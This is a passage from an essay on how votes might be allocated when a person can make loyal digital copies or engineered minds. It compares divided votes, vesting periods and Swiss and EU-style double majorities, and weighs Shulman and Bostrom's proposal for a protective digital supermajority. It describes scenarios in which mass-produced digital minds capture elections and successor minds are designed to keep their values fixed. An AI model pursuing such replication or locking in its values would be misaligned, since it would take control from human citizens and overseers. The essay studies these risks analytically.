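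A divided vote would hurt the copies most on a question that united them. Suppose the original voters favour a bill to let owners delete any copy that runs on their hardware, by 520,000 to 480,000, and all 100,000 copies oppose it. If each copy has a full vote, the bill fails by 60,000, but with a divided vote it passes. The totals are the same as in the takeover, but here the copies are defending their lives rather than their principal's tax cut. A correlation discount would not help them much either. To count as the 40,000 votes they need for a tie, the copies would need a correlation of only 0.000015, which means agreeing on 50.00075% of other questions.

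### Combining the rules

A legislature could divide one vote among all copies of a person and also exclude minds built to be loyal. Robo-Elon would then lose whether he used duplicates or new minds. But officials would need a register of which minds were copied from whom, and a reliable way to find out how each mind got its opinions. The copies who had lived apart for twenty years would still share one vote.

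Suppose instead that each copy's share of a divided vote grows steadily to a full vote over twenty years. The table shows Robo-Elon's margin with 100,000 copies. In the last column, the chance that a copy votes for him falls steadily from 100% to 50% over the same twenty years.

| Years since copying | Each copy's vote | Margin if the copies stay loyal | Margin if their loyalty fades |
|---|---|---|---|
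| 0 | Almost 0 | −40,000 | −40,000 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −15,000 | −21,250 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | −16,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | +10,000 | −15,000 |
| 15 | 0.75 | +35,000 | −21,250 |
| 20 | 1 | +60,000 | −40,000 |

If the copies stay loyal, his advantage returns just after year eight, only a year later than under the seven-year wait. With 200,000 copies, it would return after four years.

If the copies' loyalty fades, 100,000 of them are never enough for him to win. He comes closest in year ten, when each copy has half a vote and three in four still support him, for a net gain of 25,000 votes. To win that year he would need more than 160,000 copies, four times as many as with no remedy. With 200,000, he would have a majority from about halfway through year six until halfway through year fifteen.

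He could keep that majority by making about 12,000 new copies a year as the old ones drifted away. Once he had twenty years' worth, the younger copies would always make up for the older ones, and he would win every election by a small margin. A legislature would therefore have to limit the growth of the whole lineage's vote as well as each copy's share, and it would have to guess how fast loyalty fades.

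### Requiring two majorities

A country could instead give every copy a full vote from its first day, but require each law to win both a majority of all voters and a second majority, either of the original citizens or of the lineages, with one vote per lineage.

The European Union and Switzerland already have rules of this kind. Ministers from the EU's member states pass most EU laws by a qualified majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of the states, or 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and they must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. For a proposal that comes from neither the European Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 of 27.

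In Switzerland, amendments to the constitution need a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons (regions). Each canton's vote follows the result among its own voters, and six former half-cantons count for half a vote each (ch.ch, *Popular majority and majority of the cantons*). There are 23 cantonal votes in total, so a majority is 12. In 2020 a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for abuses abroad won 50.73% of the popular vote but failed because the cantons rejected it by 14½ to 8½, according to Le News' *Swiss voters accept law making Swiss companies liable for violations abroad* (2020).

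Here is what happens to two bills after Robo-Elon adds 100,000 loyal copies, if both counts require a simple majority.

| Bill | All voters | Original citizens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| His side's tax cut | 580,000 for, 520,000 against | 480,000 for, 520,000 against | Fails |
| The other side's tax rise | 520,000 for, 580,000 against | 520,000 for, 480,000 against | Fails |

He can no longer pass laws that the original citizens oppose, but he can block the laws they want, and 40,000 copies are enough to give him this veto. If he already likes the tax law, he can keep it by blocking any change. If the budget has to win both majorities every year, he can hold it up until he gets his tax cut.

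Raising the threshold makes a takeover harder, but it also lets fewer copies block a law. Suppose 800,000 of the original million voters support a law. If the law needs more votes for than against, Robo-Elon must add 600,000 copies to block it. If it needs the support of 65% of all voters, about 231,000 copies are enough.

The EU has a partial solution to this problem. To stop a few large states from blocking a law by population alone, the Council of the European Union counts a law as passed if fewer than four states vote against it, even when its supporters represent less than 65% of the population. Four of 27 states is about 15%, so a similar rule for lineages could ignore a veto unless at least 15% of lineages opposed the law. If 900,000 original citizens supported a law and Robo-Elon added a million copies to the 100,000 who didn't, the law would still pass because only 10% of lineages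 opposed it. But he would keep his veto in the table's closely divided electorate. The rule would also override the million copies even if they had long since become different people.

Requiring two majorities works less well for choosing a government than for passing laws. If a bill fails, the old law stays in place. But if one candidate wins among all voters and another among the original citizens, someone still has to take office.

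### Which questions and whose second vote

The veto would do less damage if only some questions needed both majorities. Switzerland requires both for constitutional amendments and for joining supranational communities, among other things, according to International IDEA's *Requirements for a referendum to pass*. Ordinary laws need only a majority of voters. In 2013, 54.3% of Swiss voters backed a constitutional article on family policy, but it failed because it did not win a majority of cantons. Maternity leave was an ordinary law, so it passed in 2004 even though most cantons opposed it. Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy works* describes both cases and reports that the cantons have overturned a popular majority for a citizens' initiative only twice, in 1955 and 2020.

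With 100,000 copies, Robo-Elon could pass any ordinary law. He would therefore want to classify his plans as ordinary laws, while his opponents would want to call them constitutional. The Swiss are having a similar argument about a package of treaties with the EU. The government wanted a vote that needed only a popular majority. On 30 September 2026 the Council of States, the chamber that represents the cantons, voted 23 to 17 to require a majority of cantons as well. One opponent of this double majority called it pure political calculation, according to cash.ch's *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*. Blick's *EU-Debatte* estimates that winning a majority of cantons takes about 55% of voters in practice. A committee of the other chamber has since also backed a double majority for part of the package, Meier (2026) reports in *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und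 Ständemehr für Bilaterale III*.

The legislature must also decide who takes part in the second count. If it counts lineages, Robo-Elon's copies add nothing to his total, but 100,000 new minds with no ancestors would be 100,000 new lineages. With their votes, he would win both counts by 580,000 to 520,000. A closed list of original citizens would keep these minds out, but it would shrink as its members died, until a few very old people could veto every law. Adding the citizens' human children would stop the list from shrinking, but digital children would have the same claim to join.

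Under either version, votes are equal only in the count of all voters. Votes are also unequal under the Swiss rule, where one in the tiny canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden has 40 times the value of one in Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland is not unique in its double majority system*. If each lineage has one vote in the second count, a citizen without copies has 100,001 times the weight of each member of Robo-Elon's lineage, so the second count is in effect a divided vote. The copies are better off than under an ordinary divided vote, because with enough members they can at least block new laws that would harm them.

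Switzerland adopted its rule after a civil war, when the defeated Catholic cantons feared the majority would always outvote them. Humans who expected to be outnumbered could want the rule for the same reason. But it is very hard to repeal, because the small cantons can veto any amendment that would weaken them. Original citizens could likewise refuse to give up their second count, even after the copies had become as independent as anyone else.

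A double majority has an advantage if nobody knows whether the new voters are persons. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) discusses systems that might be persons or might fall far short of personhood. If such systems turned out not to be persons, no new law would have passed without the consent of most original citizens, and if they were persons, they would have had a full vote in one of the two counts. The drawback of guarding against both mistakes would be deadlock.

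### A digital majority that protects humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a way to protect humans without giving them a veto. They compare three ways to divide the world's resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit. Giving everything to either group would be terrible for the other. But if the digital minds got 99.99% and humans got 0.01%, both could do extremely well. Total well-being would be almost as high as if the digital minds had everything. Humans might find this division more than 90% as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the economy much larger.

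The bargain is hard to keep once humans are a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom write that one approach may be to create a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the bargain, including when they design later generations.

Suppose a million humans share a country with nine million of these minds. If all ten million oppose repealing the humans' protections, Robo-Elon needs more than ten million loyal copies to repeal them by an ordinary majority, about 250 times as many as in the original election. This would deter him for a while, but if he started with 1,000 copies and doubled them every year, he would have more than ten million in fourteen years. The protective minds would therefore have to multiply too, or control how fast others multiplied.

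An obvious objection is that mass-producing protectors who reliably support a cause is also engineered voting, as it is when Robo-Elon mass-produces partisans. A law against votes for minds built to be loyal would disenfranchise both groups. If legislators exempted the protectors because they approved of the cause, they would be choosing voters by how they vote.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a related objection about the minds themselves. People accept that parents teach their children values, but many would object to parents editing an embryo's genes to give the child particular opinions. The philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel have criticised this kind of control over a child's nature. Shulman and Bostrom reply that parents can leave human reproduction to its default, but a programmer has to choose some preferences for a new mind and might as well choose ones with good consequences.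 They add that an engineered human might have suppressed desires that conflict with the added one, whereas a digital mind could be more unified, or its makers could add the preference without disturbing the rest of its life.

Neither reply does much to address the other voters' concerns. A programmer may have to choose something, but she could choose a mind that is free to reconsider its politics. And Robo-Elon would want minds with no inner conflict about their loyalty. Unlike his voters, though, the protectors would be loyal to a few guarantees for a vulnerable group rather than to a person or a party, and they could disagree about everything else. Shulman and Bostrom compare the guarantees to society's protection of minorities who are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

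Ordinary constitutions also bind later majorities, but they leave people free to want something different and to campaign for it. Minds that designed their successors to share their commitment might never want to change it, even if it proved mistaken. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn against making permanent choices early, particularly ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

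They also propose a weaker principle: prefer creating minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population. A developer could follow it by making minds that start out friendly to humans and can change their opinions. Such minds would have a much better claim to an ordinary vote than engineered protectors would, but humans would be safe only as long as most of the minds still agreed.
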